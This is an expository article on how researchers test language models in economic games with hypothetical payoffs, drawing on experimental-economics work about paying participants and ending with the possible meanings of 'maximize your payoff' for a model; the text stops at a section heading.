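# Hypothetical payoffs and what maximizing a stated payoff means for a language model

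## Payoffs in game theory and payoffs in a prompt

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Since about 2023, researchers have used its standard games to study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They describe a game in a prompt, attach points or money to each outcome, ask the model for a move, and compare that move with the one that would earn the most. The payoffs are hypothetical because the model never receives them, so it is unclear what a low-scoring move shows.

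In *Homo-Silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024) tested three models of the time in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma (one played only once) with sums in Japanese yen. Each player has an endowment, say 100 yen, and either keeps it or gives it to the other player, who then receives double. If both give, each ends with 200 yen, and if both keep, each ends with 100. If only one gives, the keeper ends with 300 and the giver with nothing. Keeping therefore earns 100 yen more whatever the other player does. ChatGPT-4.0 mostly kept its endowment, and Polachek and colleagues described the times it gave as "errors" towards cooperation. Brookins and DeBacker (2024) judged the older GPT-3.5 more harshly. After testing it in a Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of dividing money, they wrote that it "does not choose the optimal strategy in most cases".

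Those models are old, and newer ones often pass this test. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CoopEval* that all the recent models they tried consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas. Departures still occur, though. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through repeated games, most of them ten rounds long, and announced the length in advance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in the last round, when there is no future cooperation left to protect, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro dropped to zero. The frontier models played only one trial per pairing, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is too wide for that to explain.

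### One matrix

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a function for each player that assigns a number, the payoff, to every combination of actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) both use the following version, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

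| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy is a plan for choosing. In a one-shot game, it is either a single action or a set of probabilities over actions, such as cooperating with probability 0.3. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other player. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 3p on average, while defecting yields 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore yields 1 + p more on average, which is at least one point and at most two for every possible p.

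A dominant strategy is an action that earns a player more than any alternative, whatever the other player does. Defecting is dominant for both players here, but if both defect they earn 1 each, and if both cooperate they earn 3 each. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other.

### Utilities and amounts

The argument for defecting depends on what the numbers in the cells are. In game theory they are utilities, which represent how a player ranks the outcomes given everything the player cares about, whether that is money, fairness, a promise or a rival's ruin. The distances between the numbers also matter, because they reflect how the player would choose between gambles. If 5, 3 and 1 are the row player's utilities, that player is indifferent between certain mutual cooperation and a coin toss between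 defecting alone and mutual defection, because half of 5 plus half of 1 is 3. If they are dollars, the matrix lists how much each player would get but doesn't determine whether the row player would prefer the coin toss.

When the payoffs in the cells are utilities, cooperating in the one-shot game is a mistake. If a player understands the game, thinks it over and still prefers to cooperate, the stated payoffs are not that player's utilities.

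An experimenter, however, can only write down amounts. The stated payoff is the points, tokens or dollars that the instructions attach to an outcome, and payoff-maximizing play means choosing the action with the highest expected stated payoff for oneself. Such play is sure to maximize utility only for a player who cares about nothing except the expected size of their own amount. Researchers often build that assumption into the design. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, defines a bargainer's utility as the share of the money that the bargainer obtains, discounted for delay. This is convenient, but it rules out by definition that the bargainer cares about anything else, which one might have wanted to test.

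The economist Jörgen Weibull objected to the same step in experiments on people, first in a working paper and then in a chapter, *Testing Game Theory* (Weibull, 2004). In the working paper, the game form is the tree of possible moves, and a game protocol is the game form together with its material consequences, usually money. An experiment's instructions can fix only the protocol. It becomes a game when combined with the players' own preferences over the ways play might go. In these terms, the matrix in a prompt is a protocol, and which game a participant is in depends on that participant's preferences.

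Weibull's example is a miniature ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder either half of a sum or a tenth of it. The responder may refuse the tenth, which leaves both with nothing. Early researchers predicted that the proposer would offer a tenth and the responder would accept it. Many proposers offered half instead, and many responders refused the tenth, so the researchers concluded that a central solution concept of game theory had failed.

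Weibull counts five hypotheses in that prediction: the responder prefers a tenth to nothing, the responder acts on that preference, the proposer knows or believes this, the proposer prefers nine tenths to half, and the proposer acts accordingly. The experiments refuted the five taken together, and Weibull points out that the first is not generally true. If the responder would rather both players got nothing than accept a tenth, and the proposer knows this, the theory predicts an equal offer. For such a pair, the equal offer that seemed to contradict the theory supports it. The protocol has only three possible courses of play, but it is compatible with 36 different games if each player ranks the three strictly.

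Predicting play in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires fewer assumptions, which is one reason the game appeals to experimenters. Because defecting is dominant, the prediction doesn't depend on what either player knows about the other. It still assumes that each player understands the matrix, prefers a higher stated payoff for themselves regardless of what the other player gets, and acts on that preference.

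To see how much the preference matters, suppose a player's utility is their own points plus w times the other player's points, where w is the weight they give to the other player. The stated payoffs stay the same.

| Outcome for the row player | Stated payoffs | Utility, w = 0 | Utility, w = 1/2 | Utility, w = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| Cooperates alone | 0, 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
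| Defects alone | 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

At w = 0 the player is in the familiar dilemma. Cooperating becomes the better choice against a defector above w = 1/4, and against a cooperator as well above w = 2/3. At w = 1/2, then, neither strategy is dominant, because defecting is better against a cooperator (5 to 4.5) and cooperating is better against a defector (2.5 to 1.5). At w = 3/4 cooperating is dominant, so a player who cooperates every time is maximizing utility, but a researcher who scores stated payoffs will record a loss of one or two points in every game.

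A player's preferences can be more complex than a fixed weight on the other's points. Weibull cites evidence that people's willingness to refuse a poor offer depends on what else the proposer could have offered, so the same split of money can rank differently depending on how it came about. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained models to have different preferences. They first recorded "excessive cooperation" in OpenAI's GPT-4o, though it was excessive only by the standard of a purely self-interested player. They then trained one version of GPT-4o on choices that are optimal for such a player, and another on choices that are optimal for a player who also weighs what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The two versions behaved differently in the same games.

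### How researchers put a game to a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns to do this in pretraining by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text, which includes many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Post-training then uses sample answers, and rewards for answers that people or automatic checks prefer, to make the model behave like an assistant. A habit of cooperating could come from either stage. *Coopshift* (2026) tries to separate their effects by giving the same games to 21 versions of models from seven families, saved at successive points in training.

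In Affonso's version of the experiment, the prompt contains the rules, with the payoffs in words, then the history of earlier rounds, then a request for a move. The two options are labelled with neutral letters such as J and F, in random order, so that the word "defect" cannot sway the answer. A program reads the move, works out the points and writes them into the next prompt. For the model, the payoff is only that line of text. In a one-shot game there is no next prompt, so the points appear only in the researchers' data file.

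The prompts differ considerably in what they claim about the payoffs. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) gave the payoffs in dollars and said that the partner, actually a simulation, was waiting in the next room. The prompt in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "a strategic game for real payoffs" and sets the goal of maximizing one's own total. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses points instead of money and asks the model to choose solely to maximize points.

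The same prompt can produce different answers. The model assigns a score to every candidate for the next token, and the software divides the scores by a number called the temperature, turns the results into probabilities, and draws one candidate. If J and F are the only candidates and J scores one unit higher, the answer is J about 73 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 88 percent at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of J approaches 100 percent. Because a single answer reveals little about these probabilities, researchers repeat the question. Polachek and colleagues ran 400 queries per model and wording, and *Coopshift* uses 20 draws per one-shot configuration. Polachek and colleagues call their queries "subjects", but 400 draws from one model are more like one participant who answers 400 times and forgets each answer. A narrow margin of error means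 only that the researchers have measured this model precisely under this wording.

Studies handle unusable answers differently. Polachek and colleagues excluded them. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* allows one retry and, if that fails, records a defection, so its data include a few choices that no model made.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can read these reasoning tokens, but they may not be what determined the answer. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) prints several such traces from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the prompt describes how similarly the other player reasons. When told the similarity was 50 percent, the model Kimi K2.6 calculated in two separate traces that both actions had equal expected payoffs, then cooperated in one and defected in the other. The cooperative trace illustrates how a model may cooperate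 while still pursuing its own stated payoff. The reasoning in that trace rejects a premise of the dominance argument, that the other player's choice stays fixed while one's own varies.

### Three explanations of a departure

Suppose that a model meets the matrix above once per sample, with no hint about similarity, and cooperates in 30 samples out of 100. One explanation is that the model follows its own stated payoff, but noisily, because of random sampling, a misread matrix or some irrelevant feature of the prompt. *Homo-Silicus* provides evidence for all of this. In early trials the models failed to work out the payoffs from the description, so Polachek and colleagues supplied the matrix. Cooperation was then highest in whichever game came first, whatever the sum. But purely random slips by a player who prefers to defect cannot push cooperation above one half, and *Generative Agent-Based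 Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), a review, describes a one-shot experiment in which a model cooperated 65.4 percent of the time (the human average in a meta-analysis was 37 percent).

Alternatively, the model may give weight to the other player's points, as in the columns for w = 1/2 and w = 3/4. Affonso leans toward this explanation for Claude's cooperation in the last round. He suggests that cooperation may be a value in its own right for Claude, but allows that the model may just not be inclined to reason backward from the end of the game. A research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago attributes overgenerous offers in ultimatum games to training for helpfulness and politeness. This explanation is more awkward for models than for paid people, because the other player's points are as hypothetical as the model's own, and often the other player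 is hypothetical too. A model that discounts its own points because nobody will receive them has the same reason to discount the other player's.

The remaining possibility is that the model has no stake in the stated payoffs. Economists pay human participants largely to rule this out. A player without a stake gets the same utility in all four cells, so every action is a best response and the dominance argument does not apply. Something else must then determine the move, perhaps the wording of the instructions or a habit from training, and it could produce any rate of cooperation, including zero. Tewolde and colleagues gave their models selfish goals, and the models defected, but a model that merely follows such an instruction will defect every time, whether or not it has a stake in the points.

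## Why economists pay participants, and what changes when they do not

Economists exchange the points in an experiment for money so that participants have a stake in them. For decades, this was nearly a requirement for publication in economics. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, searched the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997 and found that every experimental study had paid participants for their performance. Psychologists have relied more on hypothetical choices because they believe volunteers want to do well anyway. Because the two fields disagreed, researchers have run many tasks both with and without money, so there is a good deal of evidence about how payment affects people.

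### Inducing value

Vernon Smith, an economist who shared the 2002 Nobel Prize, worked out the reasoning behind paying participants. He presented it in *Experimental economics* (1976), restated it in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980) and extended it in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982).

His problem came from studying markets. Economic theory predicts the price of a good from what each buyer would pay and what each seller would accept. Nobody can observe those amounts directly outside the laboratory, so when a prediction fails, it is hard to tell whether the theory or the estimates of those amounts were wrong. In the laboratory, the experimenter can have people trade otherwise worthless tokens and promise each buyer a sum for every token they acquire.

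Say the experimenter will pay a buyer $4 for the first token, $3 for the second and $2 for the third. If the market price is $2.50, the buyer gains $1.50 on the first token and $0.50 on the second, and would lose $0.50 on the third. Anyone who prefers more money to less, and cares about nothing else in the experiment, will buy two. In symbols, let R(q) be what the experimenter pays for q tokens, p the market price and U the buyer's utility for money. The buyer chooses q to maximize U[R(q) − pq]. If q can vary smoothly, the best quantity satisfies

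U′ × (R′(q) − p) = 0,

where U′ is the extra utility of one more dollar and R′(q) is the experimenter's payment for one more token. As long as U′ is positive, the equation holds only where R′(q) equals p. The experimenter chose R, and therefore knows how many tokens the buyer will want at each price without knowing anything about U except that it rises with money. This is what it means to induce a value.

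Smith points out that shares and banknotes, like tokens in an experiment, get their value from what their holder may claim. If Chrysler's stock gave investors no claim to its earnings and assets, they would have no reason to buy it, just as participants have no reason to buy a token that nobody will redeem.

Induced value depends on several conditions from the 1982 paper, which Healy (2026) lists in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of university course slides. Nonsatiation means that people always prefer more of the reward, so if two options cost nothing to choose and differ only in reward, they take the larger one. Saliency means that a participant's reward depends on the participants' actions, in a way that they know and understand. A fee for showing up isn't salient, because people get it whatever they do. Dominance, which is unrelated to dominant strategies, means that the reward is large enough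 to outweigh anything else people like or dislike about their actions, such as the effort of thinking. Privacy means that participants see only their own payoffs, so they can't deliberately be generous or spiteful towards each other or compete to come first.

Smith's earlier chapter explains why dominance is a separate requirement. People may find it hard to follow an auction or work out how to vote, so their utility depends on effort as well as money, and the experimenter controls only the money. In two of the markets the chapter reports, traders therefore received a five-cent commission on each transaction on top of their profits.

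These conditions give experimenters less control over preferences in a game than in a market. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, nonsatiation is enough to make defecting the better choice for a person who cares only about their own money, but that person's choices between gambles still depend on how U curves. One proposed remedy is to pay participants in chances of winning a fixed prize. A person who maximizes expected utility gains exactly three times as much utility from a 30 percent chance as from a 10 percent chance, so the numbers in the matrix become utilities by construction. Camerer and Hogarth report that this works poorly in practice.

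Experiments on games give up privacy more often than any other condition. A payoff matrix shows both players' amounts, and a player who sees that defecting reduces the other player's payoff by three points may care about that. Paying people for their points in a Prisoner's Dilemma gives them a reason to earn points, but it does not stop them from caring about the other player. Healy notes that Smith was concerned mainly with markets and asks whether researchers always want to rule out concern for others.

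*Method in Experiment* (Smith, 2002) raises the same issue in a more general form. An experimenter derives a prediction from a theory and tests it, but the test also relies on auxiliary hypotheses, for example that the instructions are clear and the payoffs "adequate". These tend to come up only afterwards, when reviewers discuss the result. As with Weibull's five hypotheses, a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong. Economists defend the hypothesis about payoffs by paying participants. Experimenters who state payoffs to a model but deliver nothing have to defend it in some other way.

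### The conditions applied to a prompted model

The ordinary prompt experiment does not satisfy saliency. The prompt describes how moves lead to points, and a capable model can repeat the rule correctly, but its moves earn no reward. In a repeated game, the model's moves do change the points it reads in the next prompt, but those points are a reward only if the model prefers reading one number to another. People who play for hypothetical dollars don't meet the condition either, which is why the human studies below are relevant.

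It is unclear whether nonsatiation holds for a language model. Smith defines it by choice, so an experimenter could test for it by offering a model $5 or $3, with no other difference between the options. A model that always takes the $5 passes, but it might do so because it wants dollars, because people in its training text take the larger sum, or because it interprets the question as a request to identify the better option. For people, there is already ample evidence from outside the laboratory that they want money, since they work for it and know what they will spend it on. There is no comparable evidence for a model that will forget the game when the conversation ends.

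Dominance strictly fails along with saliency, because a reward that never arrives cannot outweigh anything. In a looser sense it is unclear, since the stated points might still act on the model as if they were a reward. Smith allowed for this in people. In the 1980 chapter he wrote that make-believe profits may have a "game value", which does no harm to the method provided more profit always means more game value. He was less hopeful in a 1976 passage that Camerer and Hogarth quote. There he wrote that instructing people to think of themselves as making a profit can be enough in simple tasks, but that the resulting values are likely to be "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs".

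Such role-playing instructions are the closest thing in human experiments to a prompt that tells a model to earn as many points as possible. For the model, the points would compete with the wording of the prompt and the habits it acquired in training, and their relative strength is an empirical question. Longer reasoning costs the model's operator money, but the model itself may have no reluctance to reason that payment would need to overcome. Experiments that promise models tips for better work, discussed later, bear on this.

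### What payment changed in 74 experiments

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people could earn by performing well, often from nothing to a small sum and sometimes from a small sum to a larger one. They included only studies that varied the incentive substantially and reported enough detail to classify its effect. Most were studies they already knew, and they added every suitable article from four leading economics journals for 1990 to 1998. They counted results without pooling the data, and they say readers may treat the review as an informed essay.

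The most common result was no effect on mean performance. When payment did help, it was usually on tasks where closer attention improves performance. In one study, participants memorized 28 checks that an accountant might look for in an audit. Those who earned ten cents per correct answer, with a bonus for the top five, worked about three minutes longer than those on a flat fee and recalled 12.0 items on average, compared with 9.8. When they only had to recognize the items on a list, the paid group did only slightly better (16.3 compared with 15.8). In another study, people learned pairs such as "3-frogs" and remembered the noun 55 percent of the time when it was worth five cents and 18 percent of the time when it was worth one.

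Payment sometimes made performance worse. In one experiment, participants predicted from grades which students had won honors, with help from a formula that was right 70 percent of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66 percent right. Those who earned ten cents per trial tended to abandon it for their own judgment and got 63 percent right. The gap is small, but other experiments on forecasting and on puzzles that require insight gave similar results.

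In bargaining, market trading and some choices among gambles, payment rarely changed the average result much, but it often reduced the spread. In one experiment, committees of five had to agree on a point in a two-dimensional policy space, and members earned more the closer the point was to their own favorite. When each unit of distance was worth dollars instead of cents, the committees' average distance from the predicted point hardly changed, but their choices scattered much less around it. Camerer and Hogarth suspect that payment reduces the spread mainly by affecting the few participants who would otherwise answer thoughtlessly.

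Paying participants did shift the average choice in some tasks that have no right answer. People dividing money between themselves and a stranger usually kept substantially more when the money was real. Where payment affected choices among gambles, it nearly always made people more cautious. In a shopping experiment, 31 percent said they would buy an item such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9 percent bought when they had to pay.

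Economists have often assumed that people would behave as theory predicts if they had more to gain. The game theorist Robert Aumann, for example, dismissed experiments on participants "paid off by pittances". In their review, which quotes Aumann, Camerer and Hogarth found no laboratory evidence for that assumption and plenty against it. According to the abstract, no replicated study had made violations of rationality disappear purely by raising incentives. Introducing payment made a difference more often than increasing it did.

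### Effort, know-how and other goals

Camerer and Hogarth use the economist's model of a factory to explain why payment helps in some tasks and hurts in others. Labor is mental effort, which depends on both pay and how much people enjoy the task. Capital is know-how, such as rules of thumb, formulas, and experience with similar problems. Production is what the task requires to turn effort and know-how into a good answer. Payment can increase effort within an hour, but it can hardly increase know-how, which people build up over days or years.

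Extra effort does little for tasks that are already easy or too hard. On the hard ones, people who don't know a method for solving the task can't find one by concentrating. Payment has the most effect on the tasks in between, such as memorizing and clerical work. It can make performance worse if people use the extra effort to replace a good simple rule with a worse complicated one.

Know-how can also substitute for effort. To find the cheapest route across a map with many stops, a person can add up the cost of every possible route, or can work backward from the destination and discard the expensive branches along the way, which takes much less work. The same backward reasoning solves many bargaining games with several rounds. In an experiment by Camerer and colleagues, participants who were taught this method played differently from those who were not, which suggests that the others had lacked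 it. Camerer and Hogarth estimate that one session of experience has about as much effect as tripling the payment, if not more.

The know-how in this framework also matters for interpreting model data. If a model misreads a matrix or cannot reason backward from the last round, its errors are not evidence about its stake in the points, because a person with a large stake who lacked the same know-how would make the same errors.

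Apart from any effect on effort, payment also makes it more expensive to pursue other goals. Suppose people bet repeatedly on whether a red or a green light will come on, and red comes on 60 percent of the time. Always betting on red wins 60 percent of the bets. Many people instead bet on red about 60 percent of the time, which wins only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). With higher payment, they choose red more often. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people find the task boring and vary their bets for entertainment, which costs them more as the payment rises. They interpret the generosity of unpaid participants similarly, since people want to look generous and doing so costs nothing when the money is hypothetical.

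### Real and hypothetical money in games

The dictator game, in which one person divides a sum and the other has to accept the division, is the cleanest test of that interpretation. A dictator doesn't need to anticipate anyone's response, so a gift can only reflect concern for the recipient, for fairness or for appearances.

In 1994, Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared real with hypothetical payment in the dictator game and the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse. Dictators gave less when the money was real, while proposers in the ultimatum game made similar offers with and without pay. A likely reason is that a proposer who keeps too much risks a refusal, which favors fair offers whether or not anyone pays. The ultimatum result fits Camerer and Hogarth's summary, which counts the study among the bargaining experiments in which payment made no substantial difference to average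 behavior. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, instead cite the study as evidence that real money makes people more selfish, as it did with the dictators.

In 2012, Amir, Rand and Gal compared real and hypothetical payment online, where researchers typically pay about a dollar. They randomly assigned 756 people to eight groups, one for each combination of game (dictator, ultimatum, trust or public goods) and type of payment. Brañas-Garza and colleagues count this among the studies in which real payment made people more selfish, but they also cite studies that found no difference, and they ran a larger experiment to resolve the disagreement.

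In one experiment, 1,195 people in the United Kingdom decided how to divide £1 with a stranger. One third played for real money, one third had a one-in-ten chance of real payment, and one third played for hypothetical money. Everyone chose a split as the dictator, then had an even chance of being made the recipient instead. The average gift was about 42 percent in all three groups. More than 60 percent gave exactly half, and about a tenth gave nothing.

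The spread did change, and hypothetical gifts varied less than real ones, whereas Brañas-Garza and colleagues had predicted from Camerer and Hogarth's review that they would vary more. The share of people who split equally was roughly 6 to 10 percentage points higher in the hypothetical group, depending on how strictly one defines an equal split, and the share who gave away everything or nearly everything was 2 to 3 points lower. A small spread therefore doesn't show that participants took the stakes seriously. If a norm such as "split it equally" comes to mind and following it costs no money, people may agree more closely than when money is involved. A model that gives the same answer in 98 of 100 samples could likewise be following a norm.

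Four years later, Brañas-Garza and colleagues repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new participants, and this time real money made a difference. Dictators gave away 31.4 percent (£1.57) when all payments were real, 42.4 percent when one in ten was real, and 41.1 percent when the money was hypothetical. Apparently £1 had been too little to make a difference, and so was a one-in-ten chance of £5, which is worth 50 pence on average. The comparison within the £5 experiment is sound because participants were randomly assigned to a kind of payment. The comparison with the £1 experiment is weaker because the later participants were on average 45 years old instead of 32, fewer of them were women, and they went straight to the dictator game, while the earlier ones first made a series of choices about risk and delay.

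A follow-up with 299 people raised the question of whether participants in such comparisons believe that hypothetical money is hypothetical. They all divided a hypothetical £5, but the instructions used three different wordings to explain that the money was hypothetical. Before deciding, participants estimated how likely it was that anyone would receive the money.

| Instructions | Average estimate that the money was real | Share who put the chance at zero | Average gift |
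|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine that you are dividing money | about 40% | about 10% | £1.82 |
| Payments are hypothetical | about 30% | under 30% | £1.64 |
| Unfortunately, the money is not real | about 10% | about 70% | £2.03 |

Most of the people who read the word "hypothetical" still thought they might be paid. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, since 295 of the 299 passed a check at the end. If participants in earlier hypothetical conditions also thought they might be paid, those experiments compared certain payment with possible payment, and they understate how much behavior changes when people are sure they will get nothing. The published version of the paper (2026) offers this as a possible reason why hypothetical treatments differ so little from real ones.

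Brañas-Garza and colleagues go further in the working paper and say that people gave according to what they believed about payment, but the data support this only weakly. Only 18 people were certain that the money was real, and although they gave less on average, the difference could easily be due to chance. The averages in the table don't match the beliefs either, because the group with the highest expectation of payment gave more than the group told that payments were hypothetical. The only statistically significant difference is between the "hypothetical" and "not real" instructions. People with hypothetical instructions also gave different amounts in the two £5 experiments, £2.05 in one and £1.64 in the other, where they had just answered a question about real payment. This gap is unexplained, but perhaps the question made them think about money they might get.

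### When the stakes are large

A pound or five is a small sum, and some effects of payment appear only with larger ones. In 2002, Charles Holt and Susan Laury studied how the size of payments affects choices about risk. Participants made ten choices between a safe gamble that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same in both gambles and rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A person who maximizes expected money takes the safe gamble in the first four choices and the risky one after that. At a 40% chance, the safe gamble is worth $1.76 on average and the risky one $1.60. At 50%, the safe gamble is worth $1.80 and the risky one about $1.98.

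Participants took the safe gamble about five times on average, so most were mildly averse to risk. Holt and Laury then multiplied all the prizes by a payoff scale k of 20, 50 or 90. With hypothetical prizes, people still took the safe gamble about five times. With real prizes, they took it about six times at k = 20 and about seven times at k = 90, where the risky gamble could pay nearly $350. Participants facing hypothetical prizes had not foreseen how cautious they would become with real ones. Other economists objected that the large real prizes had always come after the small ones, so the order might explain the change. In 2005, Holt and Laury ran a new experiment without that flaw and again found that caution increased with the scale of real payoffs but not with the scale of hypothetical ones.

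Large hypothetical numbers are therefore a poor substitute for large real stakes even in people, who know what $350 would mean to them. Researchers who multiply the payoffs stated in a model's prompt are changing the numbers without changing any real stakes. Their results are discussed later.

In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen and colleagues raised the stakes much further. They had villagers in a poor region of northeast India divide sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth many months' wages. They worded the proposers' instructions to encourage low offers, so that there would be enough low offers to study. Refusals became rarer as the sum grew, and almost nobody refused when it was 20,000 rupees.

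This looks like the exception that Camerer and Hogarth could not find, a departure from theory that disappears once enough money is involved, and it goes against their expectation that very large incentives would add little. But refusing a poor offer need not be a mistake, as Weibull's example showed. Someone may prefer losing two rupees to rewarding a greedy proposer, yet be unwilling to lose 2,000. The result does rule out a simple account of that resentment, in which a responder gives the proposer's money a fixed weight w, as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example, but with w below zero. Refusing gives both players nothing, so the responder refuses a tenth of the sum whenever 0.1 + 0.9w is negative, which means whenever w is below −1/9. This condition does not depend on the size of the sum, so refusals should be just as common at 20,000 rupees as at 20. They were not, so the villagers'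 resentment must have grown more slowly than the money.

Errors of reasoning have proved harder to remove by paying people. For *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested more than a thousand students in Nairobi, with payments ranging from nothing to more than a month's income. The tasks covered four well-known errors, including ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case and letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. With very high stakes, the students took about 40 percent longer to answer, but their answers improved only slightly on some tasks and not at all on others. In Camerer and Hogarth's terms, the students put in more labor for the money but still lacked the know-how.

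### The case for hypothetical choice

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky relied on hypothetical questions in their 1979 paper on prospect theory, an account of how people choose among gambles. Many of the questions involved sums too large for a laboratory to pay. They defended the method by assuming that people often know how they would behave in a real choice and have no special reason to disguise their preferences.

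Later evidence shows where each assumption holds. People made similar offers in ultimatum games with and without real money, so they seem to know what they would offer and to be willing to reveal it. Hypothetical gifts in dictator games are less reliable once the sum is large enough to matter, because people have a motive to look generous. The shoppers who said they would buy a juicer may have misjudged themselves or wanted to please the experimenter. Holt and Laury's participants had little reason to disguise their choices but were still wrong about how they would react to large prizes.

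Both assumptions take for granted that the person already cares about money. People can know how they would behave only if there is a fact about what they would do with real money at stake. A hypothetical question asks them to predict that behavior, and they can draw on their experience of spending, saving and losing money. They still have their preferences when the experimenter pays nothing, although they have one fewer occasion to act on them.

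It is uncertain whether a language model has any preferences about money for its hypothetical choices to reveal. Suppose a model says that it would take $3 for certain over an even chance of $5 or $1. It could be reporting its own preference, but it could equally be continuing the text as a cautious person would, having read many such people's answers. A model could reproduce the results of every hypothetical experiment in this section without caring about money at all. The assumption that respondents don't disguise their preferences is just as uncertain for a model. If people give more in hypothetical dictator games than in real ones because they want to look generous, a model whose training rewarded answers that people liked may well have learned to do the same.

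Most of the 74 experiments found no effect of payment on mean performance. Camerer and Hogarth explain many of those results by motives that participants bring with them. Volunteers tend to enjoy mental effort and want to appear intelligent, and money adds little to these motives. The finding shows that people can do without payment when they have other incentives or when effort makes no difference, but not that a chooser with no incentive at all would play the same way. The follow-up by Brañas-Garza and colleagues adds that many unpaid participants may not have thought of themselves as unpaid.

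Researchers know that people bargain similarly for hypothetical and real money because they have compared the two. Camerer and Hogarth proposed that journals let researchers leave participants unpaid if earlier studies of a similar task found that payment made little difference, and ask for a paid condition if the evidence is mixed. An ordinary prompt experiment has no paid condition, and to add one, researchers would first have to establish what counts as paying a model.

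A model used only to predict what people would do has to resemble people, but it does not need a stake of its own. The researcher still has to decide which people it should resemble. In the £5 dictator game, those who played for hypothetical money gave away 41 percent, and those who played for real money gave away 31 percent. A model that gives away 40 percent is therefore almost exactly right as a prediction of the first group and much too generous as a prediction of the second.

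## What "maximize your payoff" can mean for a language model

Participants in a paid experiment keep what they earn, so researchers don't have to explain why a higher payoff is better. A language model's payoffs are hypothetical, so any reason for it to prefer one number to another has to come from the prompt or its training. Prompts give different reasons, and some give none. Researchers can't tell whether a move was a mistake until they know which reason applied.

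"Maximize your payoff" can mean at least five things. It can be an instruction to make a number as large as possible, as in a math exercise. It can also be a request to play a person who wants the money, a request to decide for a user who will get the payoff, or a question about what the model itself prefers. Finally, a reader may take "payoff" to mean the reward that developers used in training, which the prompt does not affect.

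### One division of $10

Suppose a prompt gives a model $10 to divide, in whole dollars, between itself and a stranger who has to accept the division. Everything in the prompt stays the same except one added sentence.

| Meaning of "payoff" | Added sentence | Correct play | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Make the number of dollars you keep as large as possible. | Keep $10 | Any other division |
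| Part to play | Answer as a person who volunteered for this experiment and wants the money. | Divisions that such people would make, about as often as they would make them | A pattern of answers unlike theirs |
| Decision for a user | You are deciding for Ana, who will receive whatever you keep. | The division Ana would want | Giving away what she wants to keep, or keeping what she wants to share |
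| The model's own preference | There is no right answer, so choose the division you prefer. | Any division | None in a single answer, only contradictions between answers |
| Training reward | You earn a reward of 1 for every dollar you keep. | Undefined, because no training takes place | Undefined |

With the plain instruction, we can judge the model's answer without a theory of what the model cares about. If the options pay $10 and $9, choosing $10 is correct, as in an arithmetic problem, and a model with no stake in the money can get it right every time. The result shows whether the model can follow an instruction and find the largest number. In a game with another player who can respond, it also shows how well the model predicts that player.

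When a model is asked to play a person, several answers can be right. In the £5 dictator game, people who presumably wanted the money still gave away 31 percent of it on average. Keeping $10, $7 or $5 out of $10 is therefore in character, and a mistake shows up only across many answers. A model that kept $7 in all of a hundred answers would nearly match the average but still portray people badly, because people differ. The right answer also depends on how the character is described. If the character cares only about money, the model has to keep all $10, and the role is then an indirect way of giving the plain instruction.

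If Ana is the beneficiary, an equal split gives away $5 of her money. Training may have made the model favor fairness, but here Ana would bear the loss. She may still not want to leave a stranger with nothing. If she has given no instructions, the model has to guess her preference, and a researcher who scores only the dollars assumes that she wants to keep as much as possible. This version is the closest to an assistant's ordinary work, because the user, not the model, has a use for the money.

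The division is evidence of the model's utility only when the researcher asks what the model itself prefers, and no division is a wrong answer to that question. A researcher who scores the answer against payoff-maximizing play has assumed what the model prefers before asking. The model's answers can still be inconsistent. If it prefers $5 to $7 when the options come in one order and $7 to $5 when they come in the other, at least one of the answers doesn't express a stable preference.

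The sentence about earning a reward only states one more payoff. Although it sounds like a reference to training, nobody adjusts the model after it answers.

### Who is playing the part

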